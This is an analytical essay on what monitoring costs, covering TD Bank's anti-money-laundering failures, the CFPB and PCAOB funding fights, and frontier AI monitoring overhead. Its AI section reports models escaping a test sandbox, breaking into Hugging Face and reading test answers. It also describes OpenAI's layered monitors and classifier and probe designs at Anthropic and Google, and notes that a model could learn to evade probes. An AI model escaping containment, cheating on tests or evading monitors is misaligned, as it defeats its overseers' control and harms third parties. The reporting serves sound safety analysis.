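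TD paid about $3.09bn, according to Monitor Daily's *TD Bank Resolves AML Investigations*. That was about 16 months of profit for TD's American banks, which earned roughly $2.3bn in 2023. The announced penalties add up to more because the authorities counted some payments towards more than one penalty. For example, FinCEN credited $543m that TD paid to other agencies towards its own $1.3bn penalty.

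Nobody has published how much TD saved, so we can only calculate how much it would have had to save to come out ahead. The violations in the plea lasted nearly ten years. Spread over ten years, the penalties come to $309m a year, so TD would have had to save that much annually to break even. If it earned 5% a year on the savings, the break-even point falls to about $246m a year.

The cost of repair makes the result worse for TD. The bank spent $507m on it in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561m in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The table leaves out interest and shows the outcome for four possible savings:

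| Assumed saving per year | Saved in ten years | After penalties | After penalties and two years of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $1.0bn | –$2.1bn | –$3.2bn |
| $200m | $2.0bn | –$1.1bn | –$2.2bn |
| $300m | $3.0bn | –$0.1bn | –$1.2bn |
| $400m | $4.0bn | +$0.9bn | –$0.2bn |

The last column overstates the loss, because some of the repair money pays for monitoring that TD should have bought in those years. But a saving of $300m or $400m a year is probably too high. It would be close to what TD now spends on rebuilding the whole programme and fixing old problems, and the bank was smaller in 2014.

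Regulators also capped the assets of TD's American banks at $434bn. By July 2025 TD had reduced them by $48bn, to $386bn, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. TD's American banks earned about 0.6% on their assets in 2023, and at that rate $48bn would earn about $300m a year. The true loss is probably smaller, since TD shrank further than the cap required and got rid of some of its less promising business. But the cap also prevents growth, and unlike a fine it costs TD more the longer TD takes to fix its compliance, somewhat like the rule that stops a slaughterhouse when the inspector is absent.

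TD therefore probably lost money overall, though this was harder to foresee in 2014. The bank's latest penalty for the same kind of failure had then been $37.5m, or less than $4m a year over a decade. Even managers who saw a one-in-ten chance of a $3.09bn penalty within ten years would have expected it to cost about $31m a year. On the incentive model, any larger saving would have looked like a good deal. Few managers are likely to have expected the 2024 penalties, because they were the largest the Justice Department had ever imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act.

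The model also treats the firm as one person, but managers kept costs flat and shareholders paid most of the penalties. FinCEN notes that the group's management spoke favourably to investors about stable expenses. TD took back bonuses from its chief executive and others, and the Justice Department reduced the fine by the same amount. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, the speech announcing the plea, puts this at about $2m, or less than 0.1% of what the bank paid. TD promised to recover more. It also removed the officer responsible for the American programme in May 2023, but she had held the post for four years by then, and the flat budget had counted in her favour for at least part of that time.

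### Repair under supervision

TD began to spend seriously on monitoring only once it was under investigation. It nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. The settlement then removed some of the bank's control over its budget by requiring it to give priority to funding and staffing the repair of its monitoring.

TD also has to pay for an outside monitor. The bank proposed at least three candidates and FinCEN chose one, so TD had less control than a company has over its ordinary auditor. The monitor is Guidepost Solutions, a consulting firm, and its fees come out of TD's remediation budget, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Says Guidepost Solutions Will Oversee AML Compliance Remediation Efforts*. FinCEN's monitorship lasts four years, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

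On a call in December 2026, TD said it expected to spend $350m to $400m on repair in the next fiscal year, about a third less than in 2026, and to complete its planned repairs during 2027. The chief executive, Raymond Chun, called the repair the bank's "top priority" and announced that TD had beaten its group-wide target for annual savings by almost 90%. He attributed about half of the extra savings to purchasing and cost control, including less use of outside contractors.

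A repair budget can reasonably fall as the work nears completion. Monitoring is harder to protect afterwards, when it has to compete with everything else for ordinary funding. Place reported in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (2026) that TD's US profits were growing rapidly by August 2026 and that it planned to open 100 branches there. More branches will mean more transactions, so a flat monitoring budget would soon fall behind again.

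Prosecutors have also pursued individuals. Sze pleaded guilty in 2022, as did four of his associates. In June 2026 a court convicted Leonardo Ayala of money-laundering conspiracy and bank bribery, in a case the OCC (2026) links to TD.

There is no clear sign that regulators have eased their restrictions on TD. The asset cap and the OCC's order were still in force during fiscal 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. In June 2026 the OCC also ordered a Texas bank to strengthen its programme and report progress every quarter, according to Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026). That one order can't show whether American enforcement overall has become stricter or more lenient.

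### The case for less monitoring

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules argue that banks spend enormous sums, send the authorities too many reports and help them recover very little criminal money. TD's records give this argument some support. The networks laundered $671m, or about $37 for every $1m of payments that TD did not monitor. FinCEN's broader count, which covers suspicious transactions that TD reported late, inaccurately or not at all, is about $1.5bn, or $82 per $1m. Most of the unmonitored payments were surely wages, rent and other ordinary transactions.

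Handling the alerts from TD's new software would have been expensive. In 2023 the bank estimated that it would have to almost triple its anti-money-laundering staff to do it. More alerts are also not always useful. In 2019 a consultant found that the scenarios that trigger alerts were badly set and produced so many that they kept staff from concentrating on high-risk customers.

TD also filed many reports that did little good, and filing ten times as many like them would have done more harm than good. It filed nearly 2,000 cash reports, covering more than $85m, on a supposed travel agency without reporting that cash activity as suspicious. More than 500 of its reports on Sze's transactions did not name him, and FinCEN says they led investigators to waste time on the wrong person.

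The ratios, however, include only the crime that somebody found, and TD had switched off much of the system that might have found more. Money is also an incomplete measure of what a report is worth. One group of customers moved only about $1m in five years, but FinCEN links the transactions to human trafficking at massage parlours. An early report could have helped the police even if they had never recovered any money.

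A bank that had studied the risk could reasonably use the critics' argument to justify leaving low-risk payments unchecked, but TD had not studied it. It carried out no systematic review of its exclusions after 2008, and in 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic clearing-house payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. According to FinCEN, when a regulator later discovered the gap, TD replied that it had always considered these payments low-risk, but then couldn't find any analysis to support this.

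The argument also doesn't excuse the failures that would have cost little to prevent. A bank that wanted the most from a small budget would have listened to its tellers, recorded the name of the man carrying the cash and promptly closed the accounts it had decided to close. It would also have kept its most productive monitoring scenarios. In 2013 TD switched off two that flagged accounts receiving money in one place and paying it out in another. Staff knew that these scenarios had led to reports the police found helpful, and some staff asked for years to have one switched back on.

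Launderers can change banks, which is a harder problem for defenders of the rules. In September 2019 TD's managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their controls on withdrawals in Colombia and that criminals were coming to TD as a result. Withdrawals there from TD accounts rose from $28.6m in 2018 to $151.8m in 2021. Some of the other banks' spending had only moved the crime to TD. If TD had tightened its controls too, some of the launderers would probably have found another bank, so stopping $1m of laundering at one bank does not mean stopping $1m overall. But the same figures are a reason to hold every bank to a minimum standard, because one bank that saves on monitoring can undo part of what its competitors have paid for.

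## Regulators with their own revenue: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the audit regulator PCAOB

TD Bank's managers controlled its compliance budget, Congress controls most of the FDA's budget for food inspections, and both let monitoring fall behind. One remedy is to give a regulator an income that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and other companies that sell financial products to households, is funded by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, is funded by a levy. In 2025 the CFPB's acting director tried to let it run out of money, and the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB.

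### How the CFPB gets its money

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The bureau examines banks and other lenders, handles consumer complaints, writes rules and sues companies. Seven agencies had previously shared this work, and Congress concluded that divided authority and unreliable funding had made them slow to act against abusive mortgages. The Senate Banking Committee called funding outside yearly appropriations "absolutely essential" to a financial regulator's independence. Judge Edward Davila recounts this history in *Rise Economy v. Vought* (2026), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

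Each year or quarter, the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The Federal Reserve earns interest on its securities and charges banks for its services. In profitable years it passes what is left to the Treasury, so taxpayers ultimately bear the bureau's cost. Congress never votes on the yearly amount.

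The law originally capped the transfer at 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The cap is based on 2009 expenses, adjusted for wage growth, so it doesn't rise with the number of loans or lenders. A director who needs more can ask Congress for an appropriation.

Unlike an agency on yearly appropriations, the CFPB keeps its funding unless Congress passes a law to take it away. But the director has to request the money, so a director can leave the bureau without new funds by not asking. This happened as early as January 2018, when Mick Mulvaney, then acting director, requested nothing for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves.

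Trade groups for payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional, because the Constitution allows the government to spend public money only under appropriations made by law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is an appropriation if it authorises spending from a specified source of public money for specified purposes, and that it doesn't have to be renewed every year. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that this would let Congress give up its main means of controlling an agency.

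An earlier Supreme Court decision mattered more. In 2020 the Court struck down the part of the 2010 law that let the president dismiss the bureau's director only for misconduct or neglect. The bureau's funding stayed outside the yearly budget, but the president could now replace the director, who had to request that funding, for any reason.

### A director who would not ask

On February 7, 2025, President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, acting head of the CFPB. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the following quarter because he considered the bureau's reserves sufficient. According to a lawsuit by the staff union and several nonprofits, he also told employees to stop all work, including examinations of companies, and he cancelled contracts, closed the Washington headquarters and fired 70 people.

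In March Amy Berman Jackson, a federal district judge in Washington, ordered the bureau to halt mass layoffs while the case continued. An appeals court narrowed her order in April, and the bureau's leadership immediately tried again to dismiss most of the staff. Mark Paoletta, its chief legal officer, wrote that about 200 people could do what the law required, according to WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. He wanted to leave supervision and enforcement to the states where they could do it, and to give less attention to medical debt, student loans and digital payments. Jackson stopped these layoffs too.

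Congress then lowered the bureau's funding cap by ordinary legislation. The budget law of July 4, 2025 cut it from 12% to 6.5%, or from about $820m a year to about $445m. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for budget bills that can pass with a simple majority.

In August a three-judge appeals panel lifted Jackson's order by two votes to one. The panel based its decision on whether the court had jurisdiction and on gaps in the facts behind the claims (Moran and Feighery, *Federal Court Vacates Preliminary Injunction, Allowing CFPB to Proceed with Layoffs*, 2025). The layoffs still didn't go ahead, because the full appeals court agreed in December to rehear the case (ABA Banking Journal, *D.C. circuit court grants en banc rehearing of CFPB layoff lawsuit*, 2026).

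By then Vought had found another way to close the bureau. He said in an October interview that he was working to "close down the agency" and expected to succeed within a few months. In November, with the reserves spent, he acknowledged that the bureau needed more money but said he couldn't lawfully request it from the Federal Reserve. He asked Congress for an appropriation instead, and his lawyers told the court they did not know whether Congress would provide one.

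### What "combined earnings" means

Vought relied on a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law. The office argued that "combined earnings" meant the Federal Reserve's profits after interest costs. Since late 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying out more than it took in, because raising interest rates had increased what it paid banks on the balances they keep with it. If the Federal Reserve took in $150bn in a year and paid $160bn in interest, reading "earnings" as revenue would let the CFPB draw on the $150bn, while reading it as profit would leave the bureau nothing to draw on.

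Fortune (2025) reports that the argument had circulated in conservative legal circles since the Federal Reserve began making losses, although no court had tested it. The word "earnings" is ambiguous, since dictionaries define it both as income and as what remains after costs. The Office of Legal Counsel also pointed out that other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act use the word "revenues", which suggests that Congress meant something different by "earnings".

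Davila found stronger evidence in the Federal Reserve's conduct. It had kept paying the CFPB throughout its losses, and its chairman, Jerome Powell, told the Senate in February 2025 that the law clearly required the payments. The CFPB had taken the same view in court as recently as 2024. The memo's measure of profit also subtracted interest but no other expenses, a figure the Federal Reserve does not report. Davila held that, in any case, the head of another agency has no authority to decide what the Federal Reserve has earned.

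Under the government's reading, the bureau would have lost its funding whenever interest rates rose far enough, for reasons unrelated to its work. Davila added that this would probably happen during economic upheavals, when consumers most needed protection. The groups that brought the case also argued that the Federal Reserve might hesitate to raise rates if doing so would shut down another regulator.

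Jackson had already rejected the government's reading on December 30, 2025, and ordered the bureau to request enough money to carry out its duties. Vought disagreed but asked for $145m in January, Banking Dive reports, and made another request in March. Orrick's *CFPB and Fed argue funding dispute is moot* (2026) reports that by then the government was arguing that the dispute was moot because the bureau had its money, and that any future harm was speculative. The government also said the Federal Reserve was profitable again. The losses the Fed still had to make up had fallen from $243.8bn to $243.7bn since November.

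Davila ruled against the government in March 2026 anyway, because Vought still intended to apply the memo whenever the profits disappeared. In September Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon became the third district judge to reject the profit reading, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. She held that the director has a duty to ask for funds, and that Vought had violated the separation of powers by frustrating a funding system Congress had created. The plaintiffs, 22 attorneys general, said their offices needed the bureau's data and complaint system. This weakens Paoletta's argument for leaving work to the states, because many of the states that would have taken it over said they relied on the bureau for their own work.

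### The position in late 2026

The bureau still exists and has money, but it is much smaller. Banking Dive put its staff at about 1,100 in July 2026, down 37% from about 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration. In March its leadership had proposed keeping only 556 of its then 1,174 employees. The bureau told the appeals court in a motion that Jackson's order was hindering the executive's right to "right-size agency operations" (CFPB, 2026).

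The leadership blamed the lower cap for the proposed cuts, but the bureau's own figures don't support this. If staff numbers had fallen in proportion to the cap, about 930 of the original 1,723 employees would have remained. In July the bureau's chief financial officer told Jackson that it could afford its existing staff "indefinitely", provided spending grew no faster than an index of employment costs. He credited savings and natural attrition. Some of those savings came from having already lost hundreds of employees, so the lower cap may still have done harm, but his statement shows that the bureau didn't have to cut its staff to 556 to stay within the cap.

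The leadership could also reduce staff without announcing layoffs. In May it ended most remote work and assigned employees to a new headquarters with space for about 550 people. Staff based outside the Washington area had to agree by July 14 to move there or lose their jobs. Whatever the purpose, the building's capacity nearly matches the size of the workforce in the plan that the courts had not allowed.

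In June the full appeals court refused to let the 556-person plan go ahead immediately and sent it back to Jackson to consider. The court has yet to decide how far a president can shrink an agency that Congress created (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court*, 2026). In July the government and the union asked Jackson to pause the dispute so that a permanent director could review the plan. The pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee, or until January 3, 2027 if it hasn't confirmed him by then.

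Johnson is an executive at the bank Capital One and was the CFPB's deputy director in Trump's first term. The Senate Banking Committee approved him in September by 13 votes to 11, over Democratic objections that he was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Vought's term had ended on August 1, and Paoletta replaced him, as Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*. This put Paoletta, who had argued for a bureau of 200 people, in charge of requesting its money. A senator's letter of December 2, published by Targeted News Service, still addresses him as acting director.

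### Safe from Congress, exposed to its own leadership

The 2010 law protected the CFPB if Congress failed to renew its budget. It gave less protection against deliberate cuts by Congress, which lowered the bureau's funding cap by 46% in a single bill. The funding rules offered almost no protection against the bureau's own leadership, because Congress had assumed that a director would want the agency to have money.

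Agencies funded by appropriations can also have hostile heads, but the CFPB's director has an unusual power, because the bureau gets no money until the director decides how much it needs and requests it. Neither the Federal Reserve nor Congress can make the request instead. The money kept coming in 2026 because the staff union, nonprofits and state governments sued, each with its own reasons to want the bureau to survive.

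The rulings also leave a gap, because Davila ordered the bureau to keep requesting the amount that the director considers reasonably necessary, and a director could comply by asking for very little. Jackson's order is stricter, requiring a request large enough for the bureau to perform its legal duties, but it is temporary. A fixed, automatic transfer would remove the problem. The House version of the 2010 bill provided for one, equal to 10% of the Federal Reserve's expenses, but Congress chose the Senate's version, which relied on the director's judgement of what the bureau needed. In June 2026 all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in, but they are in the minority and can't pass it alone (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

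### The audit regulator's levy

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board must inspect an accounting firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Proposals for auditing AI companies sometimes use the PCAOB as a model.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from an "accounting support fee". Each year the board draws up a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve both the budget and the total fee. The board then divides the fee between listed companies and broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their customers. Companies pay in proportion to their average market value, except the smallest, which pay nothing. If companies owed $300m in total, one with 0.1% of their combined value would pay $300,000.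 Broker-dealers pay according to their capital.

The board enforces payment by forbidding auditors to give a clean audit opinion to any company with an overdue fee. A listed company needs that opinion to satisfy its investors and the SEC, so refusing to pay would cost it far more than the fee.

The accounting firms that the board inspects pay it only small registration and annual fees, so they can't cut its budget much by withholding money. The companies that provide most of its funding can't choose a more lenient inspector, whereas factories in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. The fines the board collects pay for accounting scholarships, so it has no financial reason to punish more firms.

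The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025 because of a Senate procedural rule, not because it had its own levy. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its duties to the SEC. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this provision, like the zero cap for the CFPB, couldn't pass with a simple majority as part of a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it.

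The SEC can still reduce the board's budget and replace its members. It appoints all five and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can dismiss them at will. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, three months after a new chairman took over at the SEC. The board's budget then fell from $399.7m in 2025 to $362.1m in 2026, a drop of 9.4%. In August 2025 the board also postponed a new quality-control standard for accounting firms by a year. The law still requires the board to inspect firms on schedule, but it does not set how many audits inspectors examine on each visit or how closely.

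| | FDA food inspections | CFPB | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Taxpayers | The Federal Reserve's income | Listed companies and broker-dealers |
| Who sets the amount | Congress, each year | The director, up to a legal cap | The board, with the SEC's approval |
| If Congress does nothing | The money runs out | The money continues if the director asks | The levy continues if the SEC approves it |
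| Who can cut it without a new law | Congress, by not renewing it | The director | The SEC |

The last two rows show the main weakness of both arrangements. Congress removed the yearly vote on funding, but someone still had to request or approve the money, and the president chooses those people. The PCAOB's arrangement is somewhat safer because five SEC commissioners vote on its budget in public, whereas the CFPB's director alone could request $0 by letter.

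### The case against insulation

Critics of insulated funding object first that it weakens democratic control. If voters elect a president and a Congress who want less regulation of lenders, they can reasonably expect the regulator to get smaller. Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'* reports that in July 2026 Vought told a House committee that the CFPB shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged lawmakers to tighten its funding and powers. Congress is the right place to make that argument, but the principle of democratic control also counts against what Vought did in 2025. Congress debated the bureau's funding that summer and settled on a cap of 6.5%, and Vought's refusal to request any money would have reduced that funding to zero without a vote.

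Insulation also removes a yearly review of whether the spending is worthwhile. The PCAOB's chair, for example, earned more than $600,000 a year, far more than the head of the SEC. The SEC's 2026 budget cut the chair's salary by about half, but an appropriations committee would probably have objected sooner. Paying the chair less need not reduce inspections, so part of the board's smaller budget may be a gain in efficiency.

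The CFPB's supporters often cite the $21bn it has returned to consumers in 15 years, a figure repeated in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). Even if the bureau had spent $820m in each of those years, it would have cost about $12bn. That is a better return than most regulators can document, but it doesn't fully test the bureau's value. Money returned to customers is a transfer from companies, and the figure leaves out the abuses the bureau deterred and what lenders spent complying with its rules. A yearly budget vote doesn't guarantee a proper test either. Congress votes on the FDA's food budget every year, and the FDA still can't say whether its inspections make food safer.

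The remaining objection is cost. Companies can pass a levy on to their customers and shareholders, who never voted for it. If listed companies are worth $60 trillion in all, the PCAOB's $400m in fees comes to only about 67 cents a year for every $100,000 of shares. The larger cost is the extra work that accounting firms do to satisfy inspectors, which they charge to their clients. Lenders can also add the cost of following the CFPB's rules to the price of a loan. These costs don't appear in any public budget, so a regulator with its own revenue has little reason to keep them down unless someone outside it measures them.

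## Frontier AI models: what monitoring adds to the cost of computing

AI companies do most of the monitoring of their own models and pay for it from their own budgets, as TD Bank did. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its monitoring overhead at "roughly 20%" of the inference compute being monitored. Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, imply an overhead of about 1% for the classifiers that check its customers' conversations for help with weapons. The two systems do different jobs, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic is more efficient or less careful.

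### What OpenAI's 20% pays for

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems. In July 2026, it disclosed that models taking an internal test of hacking skills had found a previously unknown flaw in one of its servers and used it to reach the internet. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and read the test answers in Hugging Face's database.

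OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the system as it stood in March. After an agent's session ended, another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agent's reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to a person. Because the review came after the session, it was too late to stop any problem it found.

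OpenAI also did not monitor everything that involved tools. It had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, which was internal use of its best models and their main training runs, whereas the models that reached Hugging Face were taking a test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the newer system, which works while the model is running. First, very small classifiers called activation probes read the model's internal signals on every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When a probe detects something suspicious, the system passes the case to an automated investigator, a more expensive AI system, and then if necessary to others that use still more computing. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive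 behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Unlike the meat inspection rule, this is OpenAI's own rule, so OpenAI can relax it.

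In August the system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. The system covered all inference with tools for the more capable GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at hacking.

By late October OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and to all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). For models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the monitoring covered most workloads. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers by this point (probes, a model that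 reviews the activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation), followed by human review.

Monitoring more computing raises the total cost but doesn't necessarily change the 20% overhead, because OpenAI measures that overhead only against the computing it monitors. The percentage could even fall if the newly monitored work is cheaper to check.

Some evidence suggests that spending on monitoring improves detection. OpenAI replayed the July incident in a simulation, and the new system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the models first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That test is fairly easy, since OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the system. A real case in September is better evidence. According to webindia123, a model found a way onto the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and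 the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began looking at it three minutes later.

### From 23% to about 1% in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's published figures concern misuse by customers. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from a written set of rules, screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to the cost of computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added cost limited that version's use in practice, and they describe how Anthropic made it cheaper.

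The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's request and a smaller one for the answer, which had no access to the request. Its successor, the exchange classifier, used a single larger model to assess the answer alongside the request and cost about 50% more. Anthropic then split the work between a cheap classifier and an expensive one, and finally added activation probes. The last version costs less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

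Multiplying these figures together gives a rough overhead for each version:

| Version | Cost compared with another version | Estimated overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | Starting point | 23% (published) |
| Exchange classifier | About 1.5 times the 2025 system | About 35% |
| Two stages | Exchange classifier divided by 5.4 | About 6% |
| Two stages with probes | Exchange classifier divided by 40 | About 0.9% |

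Every figure below the first row is an estimate, because the classifiers guarded different models. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Percentage overhead depends on the running costs of both the classifier and the model it guards. If Opus 4 cost five times as much to run as Sonnet 3.7, the same classifier would add only a fifth as much percentage overhead, and the final figure would be nearer 0.2% than 1%. "About 1%" is therefore accurate enough to show the scale of the saving, but not to compare Anthropic with anyone else.

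Monitoring also inconveniences customers when a classifier blocks a harmless request. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, presumably most of it harmless. The latest version flagged 0.05% in a trial alongside the live service.

With a 40-fold saving, a company that checks all its traffic could keep doing so on a flat monitoring budget for more than three years, even if traffic tripled every year. TD kept its budget flat without a comparable saving.

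### Why two stages cost less than one

Most conversations are plainly innocent, so it makes sense to look at them cheaply and save the expensive check for the rest. Let *r*₁ be the cost of the first check as a share of the cost of the activity, *r*₂ the cost of the second check on the same scale, and *f* the fraction of the activity that the first stage passes on. Then

overhead = *r*₁ + *f* × *r*₂.

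Suppose a quick check costs 5% as much as producing an answer, and a thorough check costs 15%. Checking every answer thoroughly would add 15% to the cost. If every answer gets the quick check first and only a tenth go on to the thorough one, the overhead is 5% + 10% × 15%, or 6.5%.

These proportions match the two-stage system that Anthropic tested before it added probes. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. For every dollar it would cost to run the second classifier on all traffic, the first stage cost 33 cents and the second cost 10 cents. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the 43-cent total, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

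On these figures, running the cheap classifier first cuts the cost by a factor of 2.3. A newer, more efficient second-stage model cut it by a factor of three. Together, these changes would cut the cost by a factor of about seven, somewhat more than the 5.4 that Anthropic measured, so the published inputs are probably rounded or the formula leaves out some minor cost. Either way, improving the classifier saved at least as much as arranging the stages this way.

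By the same formula, the first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so halving its cost would save 38%, while halving the number of escalations would save only about 12%. Anthropic replaced the first stage with a probe that costs almost nothing, and the whole system became eight times cheaper. If the second stage cost the same as before, the probe would have to pass on about 5% of conversations to produce that saving.

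Once the first stage is nearly free, almost all of the cost depends on *f*, which depends on a threshold the company sets. Raising the threshold so that the probe sends half as many cases on to the next stage saves nearly half of the money. Every token still goes through a probe, so the company can truthfully say it checks everything. TD's managers faced a similar choice over their list of high-risk countries. A higher threshold is often right, but nobody can tell whether a change made the system more efficient or just weaker without knowing how many real cases fall below the threshold.

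### Why probes cost so little

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The activations contain a good deal of information about the text, possibly including whether somebody is trying to build a weapon. An ordinary classifier doesn't use them, so it has to process the finished text again from the start.

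A probe uses the numbers that the model has already worked out. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *x*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A standard formula then converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. Anthropic averages the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

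A probe or classifier does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A probe with 188,500 weights therefore does about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights does about 8 billion. That is roughly 21,000 times as many, and a bigger classifier would do even more.

Google found a ratio of the same order with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because attackers and security engineers often ask for nearly the same thing. They note that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the cost. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

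Google then combined the probe with the language model. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the requests in between to the language model. When the language model handled 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide. Another version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If checking every request with the language model would add 100% to the cost of computing, these versions would add about 8% and 2%. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public service.

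The cost of research offsets some of the saving in running costs. Probes that Google trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and training them on long texts increased the cost of training more than tenfold. Google then redesigned the probes to work better on long texts without that training. A probe also reads the activations of one model, so a company generally has to train another when it releases a new model. A customer who receives only the finished text can't run a probe, because the activations stay on the AI company's computers.

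### Two different jobs

OpenAI's system also starts with probes, but its overhead is about 20 times as high as the estimate for Anthropic's classifiers, most likely because of the steps that follow the probes.

Anthropic's classifier checks whether a conversation contains help with a few kinds of weapon. The answer is usually in the text, and a fairly small model can learn to recognise it from examples. OpenAI's monitors check whether an agent is doing something that nobody authorised. The same command to delete a folder may be what the engineer asked for or the start of serious damage. Telling the two apart takes a capable model and a lot of computing, because an investigator may have to read hours of earlier work, find out what the agent had permission to do and check the system's records.

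The formula extends to more stages by adding a term for each. Suppose the probes use no extra computing and pass 10% of sessions to a reviewer, which uses as much computing as the original session. The reviewer then adds 10% to the total. It passes a tenth of those cases, or 1% of all sessions, to an investigator that uses ten times as much computing as the original session, which adds another 10%. Monitoring therefore adds 20% in all, even though 90% of sessions never get past a probe. OpenAI's actual proportions may be quite different, but 20% is unsurprising for this kind of work.

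The probes and OpenAI's monitoring also address different risks. Anthropic's and Google's probes are aimed at misuse by people, so, as *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, points out, neither deals with a model that learns during training to avoid setting off the probe. That is a real concern for OpenAI, which monitors models while training them. A company that relied on probes alone would have a cheap system but no other check, and it might not find out when the probes stopped working.

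So a company can't cite Anthropic's misuse classifiers to defend a 1% budget for monitoring its agents. Nor is 20% necessarily the right amount. Anthropic's system also began at over 20% and became far cheaper within about a year, and OpenAI's may do the same as its engineers learn which cases need a long investigation. But the agents' sessions could become longer and harder to follow as the models improve, which would make each investigation cost more. Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to judge which effect will be larger.

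### From overhead to a share of total cost

A 20% overhead does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of its money on monitoring. (It also has nothing to do with OpenAI's promise in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing to alignment research.) To get a share of the total, one has to know how much of the computing the company monitors. If *o* is the overhead and *c* is the monitored share of all other computing, then

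monitoring as a share of all computing = *o* × *c* / (1 + *o* × *c*).

The table applies this to an imaginary company that spends $10bn a year on computing before it pays for any monitoring:

| Share of computing monitored | Cost at 20% overhead | Share of total | Cost at 1% overhead | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100m | 1.0% | $5m | 0.05% |
| 25% | $500m | 4.8% | $25m | 0.2% |
| 50% | $1bn | 9.1% | $50m | 0.5% |
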